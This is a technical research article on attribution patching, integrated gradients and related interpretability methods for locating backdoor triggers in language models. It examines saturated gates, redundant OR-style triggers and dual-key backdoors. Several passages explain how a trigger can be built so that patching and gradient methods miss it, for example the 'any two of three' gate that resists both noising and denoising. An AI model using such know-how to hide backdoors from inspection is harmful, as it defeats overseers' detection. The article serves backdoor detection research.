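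*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. It therefore gives the three features of the gate equal credit, but the parts of a real trigger need not be interchangeable. The same paper considers min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Setting either feature to 0 would bring the output back to 0. But x₁ is always the smaller feature along the straight line, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be switched on gives each a half. So even an exact integral with a clean reference can give a necessary part of a trigger a score of zero, although the trigger as a whole can't score zero.

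The scores can also be unstable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) gives the example of a model that outputs the absolute difference between two features, with (0, 0) as the reference. If the first feature is 1 and the second moves from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, the first feature's score flips from 1 to −1, even though the output stays close to zero.

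Researchers have proposed many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists some that gradually remove blur, others that pass through adversarial examples, and others that use a generative model to stay close to realistic images. These paths are mostly meant to produce cleaner attribution maps of photographs, and none removes the ambiguity in how to divide credit between parts that work only together.

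### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some critics go further and argue that methods of this kind can be no better than guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known result, which covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others, satisfy these conditions.

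The theorem is about a local question. An investigator wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a small distance δ either way from its current value, and has two candidate answers, for example that the output rises or that it falls. They have to decide from the attribution score alone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range of plus or minus δ.
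- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no test based on the score can do better than random guessing in the worst case. For any such test, the guaranteed rates of correctly accepting the first answer and correctly accepting the second add up to at most 1.

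To prove this, consider models that depend on only one feature v, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference. Completeness requires the score to be F(1) − F(0), however F behaves close to v = 1. Suppose one model is F = v, and another climbs from 0 at v = 0 to 1.1 at v = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at v = 1. Both get a score of 1, although the first is rising at the input and the second is falling. A third model that follows F = v near the input but bends back so that its output at v = 0 is also 1 gets a score of zero. We can combine any local behaviour with any score by adjusting F far from the input.

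A plain gradient does better on this local question, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the correct answer if δ is small enough. This reverses the two methods' ranking on the gate, because this question is about the slope at the input, not the difference from the reference.

An investigator with a triggered prompt and its clean twin mostly wants to know about the difference between them. If they differ in a single feature, completeness makes the exact score equal to the effect of removing that feature. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because widening δ until it reaches the reference breaks the first assumption. The theorem also doesn't directly cover features with only two values, present and absent. But its general lesson does apply when the trigger has several features. Equal scores can then accompany very different effects of removing one feature, as in the gates with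 thresholds at 2.5 and 1.5.

The theorem also implies that a score of zero on a clean prompt doesn't show that the model is insensitive to a feature, so no collection of such scores can certify that a model has no trigger nearby. But this is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist among those a network could represent, but not how often training produces one.

Bilodeau and colleagues tried to fill that gap by training ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attribution scores predicted how the output responded to changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were also near chance on the images. None of the networks had a backdoor, and integrated gradients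 used only 20 steps, so I treat these results as evidence about local questions, not as an estimate of how often path methods miss triggers.

They suggest querying the model directly. Their example tests whether ten pixels of a possible watermark affect the output by more than 1% when they change by 5%. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output changes no faster than the input. The required number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is suited to testing a suspected trigger, not to searching whole prompts for an unknown one.

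## Attribution patching inside transformers and its error corrections

Integrated gradients samples gradients along a whole path, but researchers who study the internals of language models mostly still use a single gradient because they have so many components to score. Several groups have compared these single-gradient scores with exact activation patching and proposed corrections. Their results apply mainly to the paired case.

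### The Taylor expansion

Take one component, such as an attention head at one position. Let a be its activation on the triggered prompt, a′ its activation on the clean twin, and δ = a′ − a. If we hold everything before the component fixed and recompute everything after it, the output F depends only on this activation. Exact patching measures F(a + δ) − F(a), and Taylor's theorem expands that difference as

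F(a + δ) − F(a) = ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here ∇F is the gradient at a, H is the matrix of second derivatives at a (the Hessian), and Φ contains all terms of third order and above. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

The estimate is therefore exact if the network after the component responds linearly to the patch, regardless of what happens before the component. Suppose the three-feature gate is a neuron in the middle of a model, and the later layers respond in proportion to its output. That output is about 1 on the triggered prompt and about 0 on the twin, so the distance is 1, the slope is accurate, and the neuron gets the correct score. The three features that feed it still get 0.0009 each. So in a paired comparison, a single gradient may well identify the gate and everything downstream of it, but miss the components that detect the trigger. An investigator who has found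 the gate could then find those components by differentiating the neuron's input, which is linear in the features.

Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads and badly for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Replacing the whole residual stream at a position is a large change, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small ones.

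In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used edge attribution patching to score the connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. These scores correlated weakly with the results of exact patching, with an R² of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as attribution patching making effects look about twice as large as they are. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and a least-squares line would have about that slope if the two sets of scores were equally spread out, so the slope may only reflect how much the scores disagreed. The outliers they examined were overestimates, so the study documents large errors but not missed components.

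Despite these errors, on two of three tasks the method recovered known circuits better than a slower search based on exact patching. Syed and colleagues also point out that it fails completely when F is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' output distributions. F is then zero before any patch and can't go lower, so every gradient is zero and so is every score. A logit difference is a better choice for F.

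### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives and traced many of them to attention. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from. The product of the query and a key is that position's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid function of that position's score. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on a trigger word is therefore a saturated gate.

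They compared true and estimated ranks in Pythia-12B on a pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked far too low, and these were often ones whose patch changed the attention weights substantially. The repair, called the query-key fix, computes the softmax exactly and linearizes only what follows:

1. Run both prompts. Store the queries from the other prompt, and the keys and attention weights from the prompt under study.
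2. Combine a query from the other prompt with the stored keys and apply the softmax. This gives the exact attention weights after the patch.
3. Subtract the original weights, and multiply each difference by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

The fix handles keys the same way, replacing one key at a time. A naive implementation of this step would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but with a faster version the whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

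Suppose the three-feature gate is an attention weight, and one key carries the third feature. Replacing that key moves the score from +10 to −10, and the fix correctly estimates that the weight falls by 0.9999. But an earlier head that supplied the feature to the key is not a query or a key, so its estimate still relies on the softmax's near-zero gradient and stays at 0.0009. The fix also has no effect if the gate is a neuron.

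Attention can be flat at the other end too, when a head gives the trigger's position almost no weight. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a result that says how far the score must then rise. If the weight is α and its score rises by x with the other scores fixed, the new weight is

αeˣ / (αeˣ + 1 − α).

A weight that starts at α reaches about one half when its score rises by x = log(1/α). For a starting weight of 0.001, that is a rise of 6.9. The slope at the starting point is about 0.001, so a linear estimate predicts that this rise adds 0.007 to the weight. It actually adds about 0.5, which is 72 times as much. The required rise grows slowly as the starting weight shrinks, and is only 13.8 for a starting weight of one in a million.

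They mainly studied why patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. One reason is that the learned direction can push an attention score past this threshold when the whole-state patch doesn't. They also measured how much of each effect remains when attention weights are held fixed. Across 18,221 sites in six small models, whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect. This suggests that changes in later attention weights account for only a modest part of what ordinary patching measures on ordinary sentences, although a backdoor could depend on them more.

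### Effects that cancel

The other kind of false negative in Kramár and colleagues' study comes from cancellation, and it doesn't require any part of the network to be saturated. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small.

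Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment because dropping a component's own layer removes its effect entirely. In a 12-layer model, suppose one later layer carries the whole indirect effect of −0.9. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.001. The adjusted average is 0.09. It is this close to the true 0.1 only by luck, but the component would no longer vanish from the ranking.

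GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-ranked neurons on the Barcelona prompts. To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three of them. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had a direct effect. The first two support the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop's benefit shrinks when scores are averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

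Most of the improvement for attention components on those prompts came from the query-key fix. The two fixes together make up AtP*, which found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives tested. The remaining false negatives were a small minority, and finding 90% of the important components took much less compute than finding all of them. That is reassuring for someone mapping a circuit with many parts, but the missing tenth could contain the part that recognises the trigger.

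AtP* also includes a test for components it may have missed. After setting aside the highest-ranked components, the investigator patches random subsets of the rest and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. The test uses no gradients, so saturation can't make it miss an effect. But it assumes that effects roughly add up, and triggers with several necessary parts violate that assumption.

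### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang's study, *When Attribution Patching Lies*, works on the terms that the Taylor expansion drops. The error is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),

and if the second derivatives change at a rate of at most L₃ along the patch, Φ is no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6. For small patches the curvature term dominates.

That term is fairly cheap to compute. H itself would be far too large to store, but the formula only needs the product Hδ, which a second backward pass provides by differentiating ∇F · δ. The whole calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. Zhang and Wang use it in two ways. Added to the first-order estimate, it gives a corrected estimate. Divided by the first-order estimate, it gives a reliability score,

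R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇F · δ|).

A score far below 1 means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. They recommend screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds the results. This reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

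They tested this on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Estimates for the typical head were already accurate before correction. In Pythia-410M, for instance, the median error was 4.1% before correction and 1.1% after. But errors were much larger for the heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error on the top five, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

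| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The corrections work very well in the first two rows. But on the indirect-object task with Pythia, a single correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for the expansion to be accurate.

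The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. The study also ran integrated gradients separately for each head, moving only that head's activation from a to a′. By completeness, an exact integral along this path equals the effect of the exact patch. Yet ten steps left errors of 40.6% on Gemma's factual task and 63.9% on Pythia's, almost the same as five steps of the curvature method. On Pythia's indirect-object task, 35 steps still left an error of 18.5%. Either these heads feed into transitions too narrow for the samples to detect, or much of the measured error comes from something other than linearization. If the second explanation is right, error tables like this one overstate how much error linearization causes.

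This kind of error can push an important attention head far down a ranking. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated words in the indirect-object task. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Exact patches run only on the top 20 heads by this first-order estimate would therefore have missed it. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The recommended procedure would also have flagged the head, because its reliability score is 1.32.

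The reliability score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Leaving out the quarter of components with the smallest true effects made the score far better at separating good estimates from bad ones, with an area under the curve above 0.97 in every model tested.

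Attribution patching was most accurate for sparse features. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, and even the uncorrected scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching. A single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it changes the stream only slightly. A correlation this high could still hide a few badly underestimated features.

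### Corrections applied to the gate

For the open three-feature gate at sharpness 20, these formulas give a first-order estimate of 0.0009 for each feature. The curvature term is 0.0091, ten times as large, so the reliability score is 10 and any sensible threshold flags the feature. But the corrected estimate is only 0.01, which is 1% of the true effect. Taking five steps raises the estimate to 86% of the true effect.

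| Sharpness k | Reliability score | First-order estimate, % of true effect | One correction, % | Five steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 85 | 124 | 101 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 41 | 129 | 102 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 40 | 101 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 86 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One correction adds a curvature term to the first-order estimate, but it fails at sharpness 20 because it measures the curvature at the same saturated point as the gradient, where both are almost zero. The curvature term there is about k/2 times the first-order estimate, where k is the sharpness, so adding it multiplies the estimate by 11, but the estimate was 1,100 times too small. Adding third and fourth derivatives wouldn't fix this either. The sigmoid's Taylor series around the open gate converges only for changes of up to 0.52 in a feature, and removing the feature is a change of 1. For a gate like this one,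 the series covers the whole patch only if the sharpness is below about 3.6.

The five-step method does better here because it is a form of path integration. Its steps start at s = 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the gradients are steep at 2.6 and 2.4, on either side of the threshold at 2.5. The curvature terms contribute almost nothing to the total because the sigmoid bends in opposite directions above and below the threshold, so they nearly cancel. The five gradients alone would give 85.99%, compared with 86.02% for the full method.

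It can therefore miss the transition, as integrated gradients can. At sharpness 200, none of the five starting points is close enough to the threshold, so the estimate is nearly zero. With ten steps, one point lands exactly on the threshold and the estimate is five times too large. The theoretical bound doesn't help much, since L₃ grows with the cube of the sharpness. At sharpness 20, L₃ can be as large as 1,000, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 130 steps.

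So for a sharp gate, the reliability score is more useful than the correction that comes with it. A score of 10 is a reason to distrust both estimates, and patching that component exactly takes only one more forward pass.

The reliability score can also miss the error. Suppose removing the feature also lowers the output by 0.1 through an ordinary linear route. The true effect is now 1.1, and the first-order estimate of 0.101 is still about 11 times too small. But the gate's curvature term is small compared with 0.101, so the reliability score falls to 0.09, below even the lower of the recommended thresholds. A component that does some everyday work as well as recognising the trigger could therefore go unflagged. Rounding is another problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic the output of a gate sharper than about 35 rounds to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the sigmoid's gradient then gives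 zero for both the gradient and the curvature.

### Whether the error is local or downstream

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. This seems to conflict with the earlier diagnosis in AtP* that the error comes from the softmax immediately after queries and keys.

For neurons before the activation function f, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as f″, the curvature of the activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with f″ produced errors above 750%.

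This evidence is weaker than it looks. By the chain rule, the activation function's contribution to the network's curvature is f″ multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the neuron. The local correction, ½f″δ², leaves out that slope, so it would be badly scaled and could correlate poorly with the true curvature even if the activation function caused all of that curvature.

However, Kramár and colleagues also found that in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons measured before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons measured after it. Only the activation function separates these two measurements, so it seems to cause most of the error for neurons. For this reason, they measured neurons after the activation function.

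The two studies also examined different components. Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads, which come after the head's own softmax, and did not test queries or keys, so saturation in that softmax could not have affected their results for heads. In their comparison, AtP* reduced the median error on heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because they tested their own reimplementation of AtP* and describe both of its parts differently from the original. For example, they describe the query-key fix as linearizing the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it exactly.

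Each explanation is probably right for some components. Queries, keys and neurons before activation feed straight into a nonlinearity, which can dominate the approximation error. A head's output travels further before reaching one. In the running example, an early head that carries "Quartz" forward may be several layers away from the gate that makes the model agree with the user. The query-key fix wouldn't correct the estimate for that head, but a measure of the whole network's curvature could at least flag it.

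### Other corrections

EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edge attribution patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) credits it to a 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it targets saturation at the prompt under study. It integrates gradients along a straight line between the input embeddings of the two prompts. The computation required depends on the number of steps, not the number of edges, which makes the method practical for large models.

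EAP-IG moves the whole input at once, so it measures something different from exact patching. It would split the credit among the gate's three features much as ordinary integrated gradients does, which is fine for a filter. But it multiplies each activation's total change by an average gradient, and internal activations don't generally move in a straight line when the embeddings do. The completeness guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to internal components, and a passing check on the inputs is weak evidence that the internal scores are right.

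It had the best average performance on MIB, a circuit discovery benchmark, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Zhang and Wang compared it with plain edge attribution patching on six combinations of model and task from MIB. It did better in all six on one measure of how well the selected circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but in only three on another. Their own five-step method beat both methods on both measures in five of the six.

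EAP-GP (2025) also targets saturation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, groups it with the low-compute methods that still rely on a local linear approximation. RelP (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different set of propagation rules. Zhang and Wang report that both EAP-GP and RelP produce circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully. Neither result shows how well the method estimates the effect of an individual component, and a filter needs that estimate to be accurate.

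GIM, the interaction-aware method of Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and the normalization layers. It is meant to correct for a form of self-repair in which the softmax shifts attention to other positions after a patch, making the patched component look less important than it is. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM reduced the median error on Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is designed to find faithful circuits, not to estimate individual effects.

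Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, targets errors that components share. On a single prompt, it runs exact patches on a small sample of components and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the rest of its computing time to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

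This correction is unlikely to help with a gate. Adding the same small number to every estimate hardly changes the ranking, and a median is barely affected by the occasional component with an enormous error. The uncorrected estimates already identified the ten largest effects nearly perfectly, so the correction mostly improved the accuracy of small effects.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task. If the earlier prompts are all clean, they contain no information about how the components involved in the backdoor behave when the trigger is present. Even with triggered prompts, this version measures the components with the largest estimates first, so it might never measure a saturated component.

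All of these error studies used ordinary language tasks, such as choosing a name, recalling a country, making a verb agree with its subject or completing a docstring, and none used a backdoored model. Their error rates could understate the error on backdoors if poisoning produces sharper thresholds than ordinary training does, or overstate it if a trigger's effect is strong and simple. *Patcher* (2026), a method for repairing backdoored language models, offers some support for the second possibility. It traces a reported bad response back to the input, and the paper argues that this works because the gradients from each token of the response point consistently towards the trigger tokens. This evidence concerns words in the prompt, and doesn't show whether attribution patching would also find the heads and neurons that recognise the trigger.

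## Triggers that need several parts, and behaviours with several triggers

Linearized attribution can miss a trigger for reasons unrelated to linear approximation. Suppose a backdoor needs both "Quartz" and "ledger", or that either word alone switches it on. An investigator who patches components exactly, but one at a time, may find that none of the components that detect these words seems to matter. Linearized attribution would give the same result even if it estimated those patches perfectly.

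### Noising and denoising

An investigator with a pair of prompts can run either one and take the replacement activation from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions noising and denoising. Because the patching literature uses "clean" differently, the names need translating for backdoors:

- **Noising** means running the triggered prompt and replacing one activation with its value from the clean twin. If the backdoor stops working, it needed that component.
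- **Denoising** means running the clean twin and replacing one activation with its value from the triggered prompt. If the backdoor switches on, that component was enough to activate it.

Suppose component A detects "Quartz", component B detects "ledger", and both feed component C. A and B each output 1 on the triggered prompt and 0 on the matching clean prompt.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
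|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean twin with A denoised, or triggered prompt with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean twin with B denoised, or triggered prompt with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triggered prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts from the bottom row. If C is an AND, replacing either A or B takes C from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. If C is an OR, replacing one of them leaves C at 1, so noising finds neither. Denoising starts from the top row and finds both parts of an OR but neither part of an AND. Both directions find C, so an investigator could locate where A and B combine and still miss A and B.

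Attribution patching estimates the effect of one of these patches, so it has the same limitations. When the gradient is taken on the triggered prompt, it estimates the effect of noising, so a score of zero for one half of an OR is correct.

In ordinary language models, OR gates tend to be imperfect, so disabling one input still changes the output somewhat. Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads, which take over when another head is disabled, as a kind of OR gate, and cite a finding that they make up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is often enough to notice.

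A behaviour with several triggers is also an OR. Suppose the attacker trained the model to respond to "Amber compass:" as well as "Quartz ledger:". If the investigator's prompt contains only "Quartz ledger:", the components that detect "Amber compass:" are off in both runs, so patching in either direction leaves them unchanged. If the prompt contains both phrases, denoising would find both sets of detectors, but noising misses them and deleting words one at a time fails too, because either phrase alone keeps the backdoor on.

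### Combining the two directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this asymmetry into a method for finding circuits. Alongside AND and OR gates they define ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute independently, and they derive two corollaries:

- Noising recovers every input of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers every input of OR and ADDER gates.
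- The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour on its own needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input of each AND gate.

The corollary about smallest circuits matters for removing a backdoor, because a circuit can reproduce the backdoor perfectly while containing only one of two redundant routes. Cutting that route would leave the other one working.

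A greedy search recovers only one input of an OR. It removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal changes nothing, so if it tests A first, it drops A, finds that B now matters, and keeps B. Attribution patching recovers neither input under noising, because it scores each connection with all the others intact.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this on toy gates, using ReLU(x − 1) for AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, where x is the sum of two inputs. Under noising, edge attribution patching found both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate. But this AND gate is an easy case because its function is flat only below the threshold. With both inputs on, x is 2 and the slope is 1. The claim that linear estimates recover AND gates under noising doesn't extend to saturated AND gates, such as the sigmoid gate with three features.

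The combined method searches by both noising and denoising and adds the results. It labels connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. For attribution patching, the extra computation is a gradient on the second prompt. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size, since otherwise many ADDER connections are mislabelled.

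Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small with three language tasks, none of which involved a backdoor, using three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for edge attribution patching. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For example, two runs of a method that learns which connections to keep disagreed on about 90 fewer connections on average, on the indirect-object task with 1,000 connections. Combined circuits reproduced the behaviour about as well as noising-only ones, except with edge attribution patching, where they did clearly better.

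### A gate that both directions miss

Not every threshold is an AND or an OR. The sigmoid gate with three features, at sharpness 20, becomes a different kind of gate depending on where its threshold is:

| Features needed | Threshold | Effect of noising one feature | Effect of denoising one feature | Integrated gradients score per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.5 | 0.9999 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.333 |
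| Any two | 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.333 |
| Any one | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.9999 | 0.333 |

When any two of three features are enough to open the gate, exact patching misses all three in both directions. Removing one leaves two, which still open the gate, and adding one to an empty gate doesn't open it. The combined method would therefore miss them too, although a greedy search under noising would recover two. An attacker could plausibly build a real trigger this way so that it still works when it contains a typo.

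Integrated gradients still gives each feature of this gate a third, so here a linearized method finds parts that exact patching misses.

### How far the directions disagree in real models

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term. In backdoor terms, with F as the output, the interaction is

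F(triggered) − F(clean, component denoised) − F(triggered, component noised) + F(clean).

The interaction is +1 for either input of the AND, −1 for either input of the OR, and 0 for an input that acts independently. It is also 0 for the gate that needs any two of three features, because both effects are 0.00005. A zero interaction therefore doesn't prove that a component acts alone.

They used exact patching to rank every attention head in several models by noising effect and by denoising effect. On a verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. On the indirect-object task, when the prompts had entirely different names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Because the patching was exact, linearization did not cause these large disagreements.

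In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, for example, head L9H9 copies the correct name to the output. Its denoising effect of 2.575 is the largest of all 144 heads, but its noising effect of 0.294 ranks only 12th. By contrast, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: the change in the component's output between the two prompts, the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the maximum curvature of the network downstream. A triggered prompt and its twin differ by only a few words, which should help keep both changes small, but a sharp gate makes the curvature large. It's hard to say in advance which effect matters more.

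The interaction term also doesn't show which components depend on each other. Disabling the heads that copy the name changed the effects of three backup heads in the same circuit by at most 0.02, although these three and a fourth had negative interactions, which might suggest that they duplicate the disabled heads. Identifying such dependencies requires patching components in groups, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

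### Scoring interactions directly

First-order attribution has no term for an interaction. Its estimate for patching several components together is just the sum of their individual scores:

F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ Σᵢ (∂F/∂aᵢ) δᵢ.

A sum like this fails even when exact individual effects replace the gradients. Under noising, each input of the AND has an effect of 1, so the sum predicts a joint effect of 2. For the OR, it predicts 0. The true joint effect is 1 in both cases.

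The missing terms involve second derivatives with respect to two features at once. Taking these at the triggered prompt wouldn't help much with a saturated gate, for the same reason that Hessian corrections fail for single components. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, instead collects them along the path from the reference x′ to the input x. It applies integrated gradients to the integrated gradients score itself, and for two different features i and j this gives

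Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). Each feature also has a score for its own separate effect, and all the scores together add up to F(x) − F(x′).

For the sigmoid gate, Integrated Hessians gives each pair of features a score of 0.091 if all three features are needed, 0.034 if any two are enough and −0.090 if any one is enough. It therefore distinguishes three gates that integrated gradients scores identically. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an XOR, which is on when exactly one of two features is present. Integrated gradients can't distinguish an input with both features from one with neither, whereas Integrated Hessians shows a negative interaction when both are present.

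The method has trouble with sharp thresholds, though. ReLU networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. Closer approximations require more points to estimate the integral. For a one-layer network, their bound on the number of points grows with the square of the approximation's sharpness.

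The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Pair scores alone don't fully describe a trigger with three or more parts, and a 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Janizek and colleagues also tried the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages a pair's joint effect over combinations of the other features. They estimated that even an approximate version would take 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs.

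*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every combination by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides many subsets of the input, runs the model on each resulting input, and uses a sparse Fourier transform to find which combinations explain the outputs. This scales to about 1,000 features, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20. It still takes about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it first fits decision trees to the outputs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also fits trees but computes the interaction scores directly from them, which avoids a computationally intensive conversion from Fourier coefficients.

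*ProxySPEX* relies on large interactions occurring alongside interactions among subsets of the same features. A trigger that needs all its parts fits this pattern, because its effect is spread equally over every subset in the Fourier representation. But a trigger with more parts stays intact in fewer runs. If each run keeps a random half of the tokens, all four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" survive in one run in 16, or about 125 of 2,000 runs. A trigger with ten necessary parts would survive in only about two. These methods also need an input that contains the trigger.

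### Dual-key backdoors

In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor into models that answer questions about images. The backdoor activates only when both parts of its trigger are present. In their example, the parts are a small patch in the centre of the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the model then answers "wallet" whatever the question was. The main advantage for the attacker is that users are much less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

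When every poisoned example contained both keys, the models generally learned to respond to only one of them, usually the word. Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. One part paired both keys with the attacker's answer, and the other two paired the word alone and the patch alone with the correct answer. With their best patch, the backdoor worked on 98.3% of inputs with both keys, 1.1% with only the word and under 0.3% with only the patch, which is close to a logical AND. With plain coloured patches, the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions.

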